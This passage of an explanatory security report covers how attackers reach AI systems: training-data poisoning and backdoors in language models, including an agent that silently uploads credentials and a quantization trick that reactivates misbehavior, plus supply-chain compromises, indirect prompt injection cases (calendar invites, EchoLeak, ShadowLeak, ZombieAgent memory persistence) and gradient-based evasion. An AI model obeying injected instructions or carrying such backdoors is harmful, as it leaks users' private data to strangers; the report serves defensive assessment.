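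The two experiments do not match exactly, however, because the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, making them much shorter than the poisoned documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, such as that one car brand is better than another.

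An attacker can sometimes control a fixed share of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

A bigger limitation is that producing gibberish is a simple behavior. Souly and colleagues did not test whether this behavior would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

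Hu and colleagues planted a more harmful behavior, which was to download and run a script from the attacker's server. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to teach each one to operate a computer by typing commands. With 0.1% of the initial training data poisoned, the largest model issued the planted command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger when it was a file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters.

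The researchers then cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 and tested the rare string again. It worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The gibberish experiment used a tenth as many documents, but they were longer, so the total number of tokens was similar. The researchers did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents.

Other results also suggest that no single number applies to every attack. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned language models, backdoors that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters but rarely on one with 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model was also the most susceptible to a backdoor that stopped it from refusing requests.

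Model size does not have a consistent effect either. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Under the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in their smallest model to 92.7% in their largest. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between companies and found that later training removed more of the effect in larger models. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, so neither trend is a reliable guide to the models that most organizations now use.

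An assessor should therefore estimate how many documents an attacker could plant, rather than assume that a large dataset is safe. In the case above, 250 documents were enough for one simple behavior, but an attacker with a more complex aim may need many more. The poisoned share of the dataset still matters if an attacker wants to make the whole model worse, because *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that general quality declined steadily as that share rose.

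### Labeling

People who label data can read the examples and write the labels. They may be employees, contractors or strangers working through an online service, and some organizations use another model for some of the labeling. A labeler at the bank who marks certain fraudulent payments as legitimate can cause the detector to miss similar ones. The labeler also sees customers' transactions, so the bank has a privacy risk even if every label is right.

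The usual protection against deliberate mislabeling is to have a second person label a sample of the data, or to mix in examples with known answers. These checks work well against someone who changes labels at random, but less well against a labeler who alters a few ambiguous cases, because honest labelers would disagree about those too.

Labeling can also stop an attacker who acted earlier. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a dataset with two sources, one of which the attacker controls. The attacker's changes must be hard to notice because they have to pass manual inspection during labeling. This makes the attack harder but still possible, because the attacker can add poisoned examples without seeing the data from the trusted source.

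For a language model, the equivalent of labeling is often writing good answers to sample requests. Developers use these answers to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller dataset). Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply such data, but that there is much less research on how practical this is than on web poisoning. In their own fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples did little to protect an 8-billion-parameter model from a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests.

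Pallakonda and colleagues found the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent. Their backdoor made the agent upload the user's credentials. It never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and began to work often at about 1,000. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successfully backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which would make them much easier to catch.

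A single contractor could plausibly write 1,000 examples for a large project. In a project with only a few thousand examples, one person's work would make up much of the dataset, and a reviewer would be more likely to notice a repeated command. An assessor should find out how many examples each contributor can supply and whether anyone else reads them.

### Training

During training, access narrows to the organization's engineers, whoever runs the computers, and any company to which it outsources the work. These people can do more damage than a data supplier. Someone with model control can write a backdoor directly into the weights, without getting poisoned examples past a filter. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker can also plant a backdoor through source code control, particularly when an organization outsources training. Inspecting every training example might not reveal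 such a backdoor.

In federated learning, outsiders take part in training by design. Several hospitals, for instance, might train a shared model without exchanging patient records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends the resulting weight changes to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can send harmful changes, and the server can't check the records that produced them. The operator can limit how much any one participant changes the model, but the limit may also reduce the contribution of an honest hospital with unusual patients.

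Read access is also useful to an attacker during training. Developers test a model repeatedly and record where it fails. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues warn that these results can guide later attacks. For example, an intruder who read that the fraud detector often misses small payments to new merchants would know what to try first.

The main limits at this stage are ordinary security measures. The bank can give the training program read-only access to the data, require a second engineer to approve changes to the code, and record who writes to the weights. None of these would remove a backdoor that arrived with the data.

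### Obtaining models and libraries

Most organizations start from somebody else's model. The publisher had full control of the model's data, code and weights, so the limits on outside poisoners do not apply to it. Pallakonda and colleagues built their agent to show what a dishonest publisher could do. Once the date trigger appeared, the agent added the credential upload to at least 99.6% of requests while still doing what the user asked. In the main tests, its replies never mentioned the upload. Its scores on standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

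A buyer can inspect what such an agent does instead of relying on its replies. Pallakonda and colleagues built a program that checks each command before it runs. It caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. However, all the malicious commands were the same, so a more varied attack might get past it.

Model files can also contain conventional malicious code. Developers have often saved models in pickle, a Python format whose files can run commands when loaded. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. At least one would have given an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. Newer formats that store only the weights and basic descriptive information prevent this attack.

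Attackers can also get in through libraries, as several documented cases show. Between December 25 and 30, 2022, people who installed the nightly test version of PyTorch on Linux with pip, the standard Python installer, also received a malicious package called torchtriton. According to PyTorch, its own download site held a genuine package of that name, but someone had uploaded the malicious one to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library site, and pip gave PyPI priority.

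When a program loaded the package, it uploaded system information, the keys used to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The stable version of PyTorch was not affected. The uploader later denied malicious intent and reported deleting the data, but Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* treats this as unverified and advises affected users to replace their keys.

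A larger attack, on March 24, 2026, involved LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use language models from many providers. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), it began with a compromise of Trivy, a tool that checks software for vulnerabilities, which exposed a token (a kind of password for programs). The attackers then published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the library was normally downloaded about 3.4 million times a day and that PyPI blocked it after about three hours. At that rate, three hours would bring about 425,000 downloads, though many would be of older, safe versions.

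Estimates of the damage are less certain. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) counts more than 2,500 affected organizations, but that figure comes from an AI-generated summary, and the attackers may not have used every credential they stole.

About five weeks later, on April 30, attackers used a compromised publisher account to release two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* describes code that collected developers' credentials and published further infected packages. Paganini (2026) reported in *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* that the code ran as soon as a developer loaded the library.

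In all three cases, the attackers could run code on computers where people build AI systems, and they used that access to steal conventional secrets. An assessor should treat these thefts as part of the risk to the model, because the stolen credentials may give write access to datasets and weights. The bank could reduce the risk by installing only software versions it has already checked. A company that had fixed its LiteLLM version at 1.82.6 would not have installed the malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. However, checking each new version first would also delay security fixes.

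### Converting or compressing the model

Anyone who converts a model to a new format, or compresses it by storing its weights less precisely, reads the original weights and writes new ones, so a dishonest converter has model control. The converter may be a stranger, because volunteers publish compressed copies of popular models and many people download those instead of making their own.

The original publisher can also attack through compression without any access to the conversion. Suppose that the conversion rounds each weight to the nearest tenth, so that 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. The attacker would proceed as follows:

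1. Train a model that misbehaves, and work out what its weights will be after rounding.
2. Find the range of original values that would round to each of those weights.
3. Train the model again to behave well, while keeping every weight within its range.

The published model then passes its tests, but when the buyer compresses it, rounding restores the weights of the misbehaving version. Egashira, Vero and colleagues demonstrated this method in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), where one attack made a compressed model write insecure code. The buyer's compression triggers the misbehavior, so the attacker never needs access to the deployed system.

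The attacker has to predict how the buyer will compress the model, since a different rounding method may not restore the bad weights. In practice, this limits the attacker only slightly because a few free tools are very popular. Even tests of the compressed version will miss the misbehavior unless they cover what the attacker planted.

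## Access while the system is in use

A model in use has to accept input from people its developer doesn't know. A bank's fraud detector checks payments from strangers, and an email assistant processes messages from anyone who has the address. Attackers at this stage often don't need to break in, because the system gives them some access as part of its normal operation.

| Access point | What the attacker controls | What comes back | What narrows it |
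|---|---|---|---|
| Direct queries | The text or file that the model receives | Scores, or only a final answer | Less detailed answers, limits on queries |
| Physical scene | An object, sound or light near a sensor | Whatever the attacker can see the system do | Additional sensors, fallback procedures |
| Fetched or received content | A web page, email or invitation | Nothing, unless the system can send data out | Filtering, keeping untrusted text away from tools |
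| Tool outputs and memory | A service's reply, or a saved note | Usually nothing directly | Replies in a fixed format, review of saved notes |
| User feedback | Ratings, corrections and new examples | The behavior of later versions | Data validation, limits on each user's influence |
| Host machine | Programs or permissions on the computer | Possibly weights, conversations or memories | Separate machines, fewer permissions |

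### Direct queries

With query access, an attacker sends inputs to a model and sees its outputs. Bitton and colleagues divide this access by what the model returns. A score-based query returns the model's confidence in each possible answer, such as a 62% chance that a payment is fraudulent. A decision-based query returns only the final answer, such as "blocked". Scores help an attacker more, because a small change to the payment may move the score even when the decision stays the same.

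Some attackers only need to see a system's outputs. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a Japan AI Safety Institute guide to known attacks, describes prompt stealing, in which an attacker works backwards from an AI-generated picture to the text prompt that produced it. The picture may be on a public web page, so the attacker doesn't need to query the model.

How easily an attacker can query a model depends on the system around it. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods of evading classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would cost less than $10 on an online service that charges a fraction of a cent per query. A fraud detector that only processes real payments is much harder to query. A criminal with a stolen card learns only whether each payment is approved or blocked, and the bank would probably cancel the card after a few blocked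 payments, so 1,000 queries could use up hundreds of cards. If the bank also let merchants enter any transaction and see its score, the same model would be far more exposed.

An owner can narrow this access by returning only the final answer, rounding the scores, or limiting how many queries each customer may send. Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get around query limits. For example, if each account is limited to 100 queries a day, an attacker would need ten days to send 1,000 queries from one account but could send them all in a day from ten.

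Query limits also do little against attacks that need few queries. Kiribuchi and colleagues list "massive queries" as a requirement for copying a model, but they found that some ways to tell whether a record was in the training data need only ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a small, fixed set of questions revealed more than 60% of the hidden system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. A developer should therefore assume users can read the system prompt, and keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

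Kiribuchi and colleagues recommend defending against energy-latency attacks by stopping any request that exceeds a set limit on time or power. The DoD guide adds that queries can also raise the cost of monitoring, so an attacker can target the monitoring itself. For example, if the bank sends every odd-looking payment to a human reviewer, an attacker could make thousands of odd but harmless payments to keep the reviewers busy.

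### The scene in front of a sensor

Vassilev and colleagues treat all control over a deployed predictive model's inputs as one capability, testing data control. Bitton and colleagues give sensors their own category, which covers an attacker who can manipulate an object in a camera's view. An assessment should separate direct control of the input from control through a sensor, because a person who uploads a photograph to a face-recognition service can set every pixel, while a person standing in front of a camera can't set any of them exactly.

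An attacker who alters physical objects controls the model's input less precisely than one who edits a digital file, because the camera turns the scene into pixels and the result changes with distance, angle and lighting. The camera may also fail to record fine detail. A faint pattern that fools a classifier in a digital file may therefore stop working when printed and held up to the camera. To compensate, attackers can design a pattern that works across many simulated viewpoints, a technique called expectation over transformation. Systems that locate objects in a scene as well as naming them are even harder to fool because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, the attacker has to succeed in several regions of the image, at different scales.

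The attacker often gets worse feedback too. Someone testing a disguise at an automatic gate learns only whether the gate opens, which amounts to a decision-based query. If a camera silently records faces, a person trying to hide from it may learn nothing.

A physical attacker needs no account, password or network connection. Researchers have used printed eyeglass frames to make face-recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. Disconnecting the systems from the internet would not have stopped this. The materials can be cheap, but the attacker has to get them in front of the sensor and may be caught doing so.

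*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* recommends countering sensor manipulation by combining several sensors, testing under varied conditions, looking for anomalies and preparing fallback procedures. A vehicle could compare a speed sign with its map and slow down if they disagree. A bank that checks customers' faces through their phones can require a live picture instead of an uploaded file. This requirement prevents a customer from controlling the exact pixels only if they can't replace the camera's signal with a prepared video.

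### Direct and indirect paths

The same paper, from July 2026, recommends that security testers map every way an attacker could influence the AI component's behavior. On a direct path, the attacker interacts with the component, for example by typing a prompt. On an indirect path, the attacker changes or places content that the component later observes, retrieves, summarizes, classifies or acts on. Login pages and query limits restrict only direct paths, because an attacker on an indirect path never logs in.

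The paper's running example is an assistant for a security operations center, the team that watches an organization's networks for intrusions. The assistant summarizes alerts, looks up information about threats and recommends a severity rating for each incident. An attacker plants instructions in a source the assistant will consult. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst looks at it. Because the attacker has not stolen a password or altered a server, a conventional test might record no intrusion.

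*Rethinking Penetration Testing* would count this as a successful penetration, because the attacker made the system defeat one of its operational objectives. The tester has to state these objectives in advance, for instance that an analyst must confirm any downgrade of a serious incident. A wrong answer that no attacker caused does not count. The attacker under consideration must also have access to the path used, so planting text on a web page counts only if the assistant routinely reads the web.

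*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that in indirect prompt injection, the agent follows instructions from an outside source that has no authority to give them. An attacker can arrange this with few resources. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of assistants powered by Google's Gemini models, attackers only had to send an email or a calendar invitation with a simple prompt in the subject line. The study aimed to disprove the belief that attacks on deployed language models require inside knowledge, expensive processors or expertise in machine learning.

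Attacks do not always succeed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites an evaluation of coding agents, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, in which 50–80% of attacks succeeded across several model families. Developers have since released newer models, and the success rate also depends on the attack and the tools available, so an assessor should test the actual system instead of relying on a published rate.

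### NIST's capabilities for generative AI

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attackers of predictive AI and four for attackers of generative AI.

| Capability | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Yes | Yes |
| Label limit | Yes | Not listed |
| Source code control | Yes | Not listed |
| Model control | Planting a trigger, or sending harmful updates in federated learning | Changing the weights, including through a public fine-tuning service |
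| Testing data control | Yes | Not listed |
| Query access | Returns labels or confidence values | Also varies with the customer's control over how the model writes |
| Resource control | Not listed | Yes |

The most important addition is resource control, the capability that makes indirect prompt injection possible. This addition also helps to explain why the generative list omits testing data control. A language model's input at deployment comes partly from the user and partly from other sources, and the list has a separate capability for each.

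Query access is also more varied for generative AI. Some services let customers set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, or make particular words more or less likely. Some return several alternative answers, or the probability of each word, which is roughly equivalent to a score-based query. Withholding these options can make attacks harder, but Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that it can also hinder legitimate uses.

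An attacker may be able to gain model control by becoming a customer. A provider may keep its weights secret but let customers fine-tune the model on their own examples. This gives each customer limited write access to a version of the model, which a malicious customer can use to train away the model's refusals. The provider can check the examples and test the resulting version, but the customer still has much more access than someone who can only send queries.

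The list of four attacker capabilities for generative AI omits source code control, but attackers can reach the code around language models too, as the malicious releases of LiteLLM in March 2026 showed. NIST's taxonomy discusses such dependencies under supply chains, so an assessor working only from the four capabilities would need to add them.

### From a calendar invitation to a data leak

In January 2026, researchers at the company Miggo Security disclosed an indirect prompt injection against Gemini, which can answer questions about a user's Google Calendar. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), the attack worked as follows:

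1. The attacker created a calendar event, wrote instructions for Gemini in its description, and invited the target.
2. Nothing happened until the target asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday.
3. To answer, Gemini read the target's events, including the attacker's, and followed the instructions in the description.
4. Gemini summarized the target's private meetings for a particular day, created a new event and put the summary in its description.
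5. Gemini gave the target a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

The attacker could add to the calendar at the start, as almost anyone can, and could read part of it by the end. The calendar's privacy controls did not prevent this, because Gemini was using the target's legitimate access. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without its authority has tricked it into using that authority for them.

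The flaw has since been fixed. The designers could have stopped the attack at several steps. The calendar could have withheld descriptions from unknown senders from Gemini until the target accepted the invitation. Gemini could have required the target's confirmation before creating an event, which would have shown the target that something was wrong. Hiding new events from outsiders by default would have kept the attacker from reading the event, although it would still have appeared.

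### Tools and permissions determine the harm

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) analyzes an earlier demonstration, from August 2025, in which the same entry point, a malicious calendar invitation, led to a very different result. The assistant was on an Android phone and had a tool for opening links. The injected instructions made it open a video call, so the attacker could watch the victim. An assessor who rated "malicious invitation" as a single risk would miss the difference in results.

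The permissions that matter most to an attacker who wants data are what the assistant can read and how it can send anything out. EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined both. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains, the attacker sent an email with instructions that made Copilot retrieve some of the organization's other content and encode it in a web request that the attacker could observe.

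*EchoLeak* (2025) calls this the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Zero-click" means the victim does not have to open a link or file. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers. Specialists can disagree about how serious the same attack path is. Microsoft scored the severity of this one at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

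The route by which data leaves the system can also determine who can detect an attack. In a similar demonstration called ShadowLeak, an email with hidden text made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search the user's Gmail inbox and send data to the attacker's website. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company computers might have no record of it. A company that relies on monitoring its own network would need the provider to watch for such requests.

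OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so that it could no longer attach stolen data to them. Radware, the company that had found ShadowLeak, then got around the fix. In its new attack, ZombieAgent, the malicious email supplied ready-made addresses that each stood for one character, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them in order. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that OpenAI fixed this too, in mid-December 2025. The first fix had blocked one way of encoding the data, but the agent could still read private mail, follow instructions written by strangers and open their links.

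A more thorough remedy is to stop any one model from doing all three. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model deal with untrusted sources only through a well-defined interface. For instance, a model with no tools could read incoming mail and pass only a date, a time and a sender's name to a second model that can create events. An attacker could still falsify the date, but could not pass on a paragraph of instructions. The assistant would be less flexible, because it could no longer act on a request such as "move the meeting if Anna can't come".

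### Tool outputs and memory

Tool results need the same caution as email. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* lists database records and replies from online services among the places where an attacker can put instructions. Suppose a customer types a complaint into a form on a company's website, and weeks later an employee's assistant looks up that customer. The assistant then reads text that a stranger wrote, even though the record comes from the company's own database. An assessor should therefore trace each piece of text back to its author instead of trusting everything from an internal system.

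Tools from outside suppliers add another access path. If an assistant uses a third-party currency converter, whoever controls that service can put text into the assistant's next prompt. Requiring the converter to return only a number would narrow this path considerably. The supplier could still return a false number, so the company might check large conversions against a second source.

An attacker gains time by storing malicious instructions in the assistant's memory. In the phone demonstration, the malicious text took effect only if the assistant retrieved the invitation, which *The Promptware Kill Chain* says was not guaranteed. Instructions in memory can last longer, and TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that Radware stored some in ChatGPT's memory. Radware also showed that an infected assistant could use the victim's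 inbox to spread the attack, much like a computer worm.

Deleting the original email would not remove an instruction the assistant had already saved. An organization therefore needs a way to inspect and clear memories after an attack, and ideally a record of which document led to each one. It can also stop the assistant from saving anything while reading outside content, although the assistant would then fail to save some useful facts from legitimate messages.

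### The host machine

Attackers who can run programs on the computer that hosts a model have access that no user of the model should have. They can use it, for example, to carry out Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips. A program that repeatedly accesses the same row of memory can cause electrical interference that flips bits in neighboring rows. If those rows hold a model's weights, the model changes while it is running. The file on disk stays intact, so a check of its hash would still pass.

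Kiribuchi and colleagues report that even one flipped bit can significantly degrade a neural network. The FrameFlip attack alters the running code instead of the weights and works without detailed knowledge of the model's structure. Other researchers have used Rowhammer to recover part of a model's weights. Such attacks require access to the physical memory, so they are impractical for most outsiders but more plausible on a cloud computer that several customers share. Better memory hardware and randomized memory allocation reduce the risk, and a dedicated machine prevents other customers from accessing the memory.

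Misused permissions are a more ordinary danger. The Hacker News also reports that the company XM Cyber studied Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building AI systems, and found that an attacker with minimal permissions could take over a more powerful account that the platform uses internally. The attacker could then read all chat sessions and the memories of language models. Google said the services were working as intended, which left customers to review who holds even a basic "Viewer" role. At the email assistant's company, an attacker with such a role might read the assistant's conversations without sending it a message.

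### Feedback, updates and retirement

Some access that looks temporary lasts longer or comes back, especially when a system retrains on data from its own operation. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that a typical system does this. For example, if an email provider's spam filter learns from a "not spam" button, a spammer can open accounts, send spam to them and press the button. The spammer then controls both the examples and their labels, and doesn't have to wait for an employee to label each message.

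The spammer sees the effect of an attack in the behavior of the filter's next version. If the provider retrains every night, the spammer can adjust the attack and see the result 365 times a year, compared with four if it retrains every quarter. But a filter retrained quarterly would also miss new kinds of spam for months. The provider would probably notice a sudden surge of "not spam" reports when it validates the new data, but it might miss reports that arrive gradually. It can also limit how much any one account affects the filter, and test each version on messages that users had no part in choosing.

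Updates to the surrounding software can also open new paths. Connecting ChatGPT to services such as Gmail and Google Drive made it more useful, but it also let injected instructions reach more data. The problem can also return after a fix, as it did with Microsoft's Copilot. More than a year after EchoLeak was discovered, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another chain of flaws, called CoSnitch, which used malicious links and poisoned memory to leak data. Microsoft patched that too, but on December 5, 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, called ReLeak. A patch can close one route, but an assistant that handles email still has to read messages from strangers.

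Attackers can read a system's logs and sometimes add text to them. A log of an assistant's conversations may contain the same private data as the mailbox, often with weaker protection. If another AI system reads the logs, like the network-monitoring agent that Smith and Ingram describe, an outsider may be able to send it instructions through them. Many servers record the username entered in a login attempt, so even someone who fails to log in can add text that the agent will read. The owner can delete logs sooner, but investigators may need old entries to work out how an attack began.

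A retired system still poses a risk if copies of it remain. The DoD guide requires disposal to cover the model's data, weights and test results, and the containers (packaged software) and web applications that the system used. Old test results may show where a successor is weak, and weights tuned on patient records may still reveal something about the patients. The department destroys the encryption keys for data stored in the cloud, which makes the data unreadable, so nobody has to find every disk. This works only for copies encrypted with those keys. The owner must also find any files that engineers downloaded to their own computers, and cancel the passwords and access tokens that the system's tools used.

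## Levels of knowledge and the attacks each allows

Two people with the same access to a bank's fraud detector can have very different chances of getting past it. A former employee who remembers which inputs matter most may need only one well-planned payment, while a stranger may need hundreds of attempts. Researchers usually classify an attacker's knowledge as white-box (full), gray-box (partial) or black-box (little or none). But they define these terms differently, so an assessor can't tell from the label alone what the attacker knows.

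### Conflicting definitions

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture (how the model's layers are arranged) and the hyperparameters (settings developers choose before training, such as how strongly each error adjusts the weights). Their black-box attacker has minimal knowledge but may still be able to query the model. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US research organization RAND, defines both terms more narrowly. Its white-box attacker has an exact copy of the model, while its black-box attacker has no access to the model and so must build a surrogate, a stand-in on which to prepare attacks.

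Mixing the two definitions could lead to a serious error. If a test finds that a model resists black-box attacks in RAND's sense, that is no evidence that it would resist a customer who can send it 10,000 queries, although NIST would also call that customer a black-box attacker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) had already noted in *ZOO* that the definition varied. They reserved "black-box" for attackers who can send queries and used "no-box" for those who can't.

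Some definitions differ even more. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), a study of backdoors, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture and the data distribution, and a black-box attacker as one who does not even know what task the model performs. Part of the difference is due to timing, since someone who poisons training data acts before the final weights exist, so "full knowledge" can't include those weights.

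*Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey of ways to tell whether a record was in a model's training data, criticizes some research for describing gray-box attacks as black-box. In the survey's terms, a gray-box attacker can query the model and has part of the training data. The survey's white-box attacker has the full training set, which is an odd assumption for this kind of attack because an attacker who has the set can look the record up.

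Vassilev and colleagues define "white-box" in two ways. Their general definition requires knowledge of the training data, and they give an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the data as an example of a gray-box attacker. In their discussion of evasion, "white-box" means full knowledge of the architecture and parameters. An attacker who downloads a public model whose developer kept the training data secret is therefore gray-box under the first definition and white-box under the second.

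### Recording each item separately

An assessor can avoid most of this confusion by recording separately whether the attacker knows the training data, the features (the model's inputs, which software often calculates from raw data), the learning algorithm and the parameters. For example, a bank's detector might divide a $400 payment by the customer's average payment and use the result as a feature. An attacker who has stolen the bank's records but doesn't know about this calculation would struggle to predict how changing the payment affects the model.

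Bitton and colleagues divide knowledge more finely. The examples from the fraud detector are additions.

| Level | What the attacker knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | The whole pipeline, including the data, algorithm and model | An engineer who built the detector |
| Model knowledge | The exact model | The bank uses a published model |
| Hyperparameter knowledge | The algorithm and its exact settings | A leaked configuration file |
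| Algorithm knowledge | The algorithm but not its settings | A press release that mentions a neural network |
| Training data knowledge | Some or all of the data, including how the bank calculates the features | A copy of the feature store |
| Raw data knowledge | The data but not the feature calculations | Stolen transaction records |
| Data property knowledge | Statistical properties of the data | The typical size of a payment |
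| Task knowledge | The general type of input and output | The detector takes payments and flags fraud |

An attacker can have the knowledge described at one level without having the knowledge at another. The thief with the transaction records may not know which algorithm the bank uses, and a reader of the press release has seen no data. An assessor should therefore tick every level that applies instead of choosing one. It also helps to add a line for the defenses around the model, such as a filter that rejects unusual inputs, because the list has no separate level for them.

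Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, examined 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that they were based on widely varying assumptions. They replaced the single "black-box" label with a record of whether the attacker can send queries before the final attempt, how much detail the model returns, and the quality and quantity of the data the attacker starts with. For example, a malware author who can't test a file against the victim's filter has no interactive queries. Someone who runs a model in an encrypted enclave on their own computer can't read the weights but can query the model as often as they like.

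Bitton and colleagues also match techniques to the knowledge and access that each requires. The main ones are as follows.

| Technique | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion by computing gradients | Perfect | Queries, to deliver the altered input |
| Evasion by estimating gradients from scores | Task | Score-based queries |
| Evasion by searching with answers alone | Task | Decision-based queries |
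| Evasion by transfer | Task and data properties | Similar data, and very few queries |
| Poisoning by computing gradients | Perfect | Write access to training data, and queries |
| Poisoning by transfer | Task and data properties | Write access to training data, similar data, and very few queries |
| Membership inference with shadow models | Part of the training data | Score-based queries |
| Model extraction | Limited knowledge of the task | Queries |

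Shadow models are models that the attacker trains on known data. Models often behave differently on examples they were trained on, so the attacker studies this difference in the shadow models and looks for it in the target's scores.

As the table shows, lack of knowledge rarely rules out a whole family of attacks. More often, the attacker has to use another technique that takes more resources or works less well. For example, a poisoner who can't compute gradients can still flip labels, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that ruining the whole model this way may require flipping the labels on a large percentage of the data.

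### Computing the gradient

To compare the evasion techniques, suppose a fraud detector has three inputs, scaled to a similar range: the amount of the payment, the age of the account and the number of recent payments. It multiplies them by weights of 0.5, −1 and 2, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. The bank blocks any payment that scores above zero. A criminal's payment scores 0.3.

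A white-box attacker can read the weights and so knows which way to change each input. To lower the score, the attacker decreases inputs with positive weights and increases inputs with negative weights.

| Input | Weight | Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Account age | −1 | +0.1 | −0.10 |
| Recent payments | 2 | −0.1 | −0.20 |
| Total | | | −0.35 |

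The score falls from 0.3 to −0.05, so the bank approves the payment. There are eight ways to move all three inputs up or down by 0.1, and only this one works. An attacker who chose at random would fail seven times out of eight.

The list of how fast the score changes with each input is the gradient. In this detector it is simply the list of weights, and it is the same for every payment. In a neural network the gradient varies from one input to another, but anyone who has the weights can compute it with the method that developers use in training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a formula known as the fast gradient sign method:

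x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered input, y the correct answer and θ the model's parameters. J is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change. For the criminal's payment the correct answer is "fraudulent", so the loss rises as the score falls. The signs are therefore −1, +1 and −1, and with ε at 0.1 the formula gives the changes in the table.

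The total effect is ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, here 0.1 × 3.5. More inputs make the sum larger, so a model with many inputs may be vulnerable to tiny changes to each one. If a linear detector had 268,203 inputs, as one common image classifier does, and weights of the same average size, changing each input by about one millionth would cancel a score of 0.3.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of its range. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on their argument that neural networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. It found that the path from an ordinary image to an altered one crosses many regions in which the network follows different linear rules. The small detector shows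 how the attack works, but it isn't a reliable guide to how large a change a neural network will tolerate.

A network's gradient changes as the input changes, so attackers often take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with taking a single step on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The model misclassified 49.2% of the images after a single step and 99.6% after ten smaller ones.

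An attacker who knows the weights may still be unable to change every input. If the criminal has only one stolen card, the age of the account is fixed, and the other two inputs would have to move by more than 0.12 each instead of 0.1. In security applications the constraints are often much tighter. A malware author, for example, can make only changes that leave the program working.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

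An attacker who can't read the weights may be able to measure them. Suppose the bank lets merchants submit a transaction and see its raw score. The attacker needs four queries:

1. Submit the original payment, which scores 0.3.
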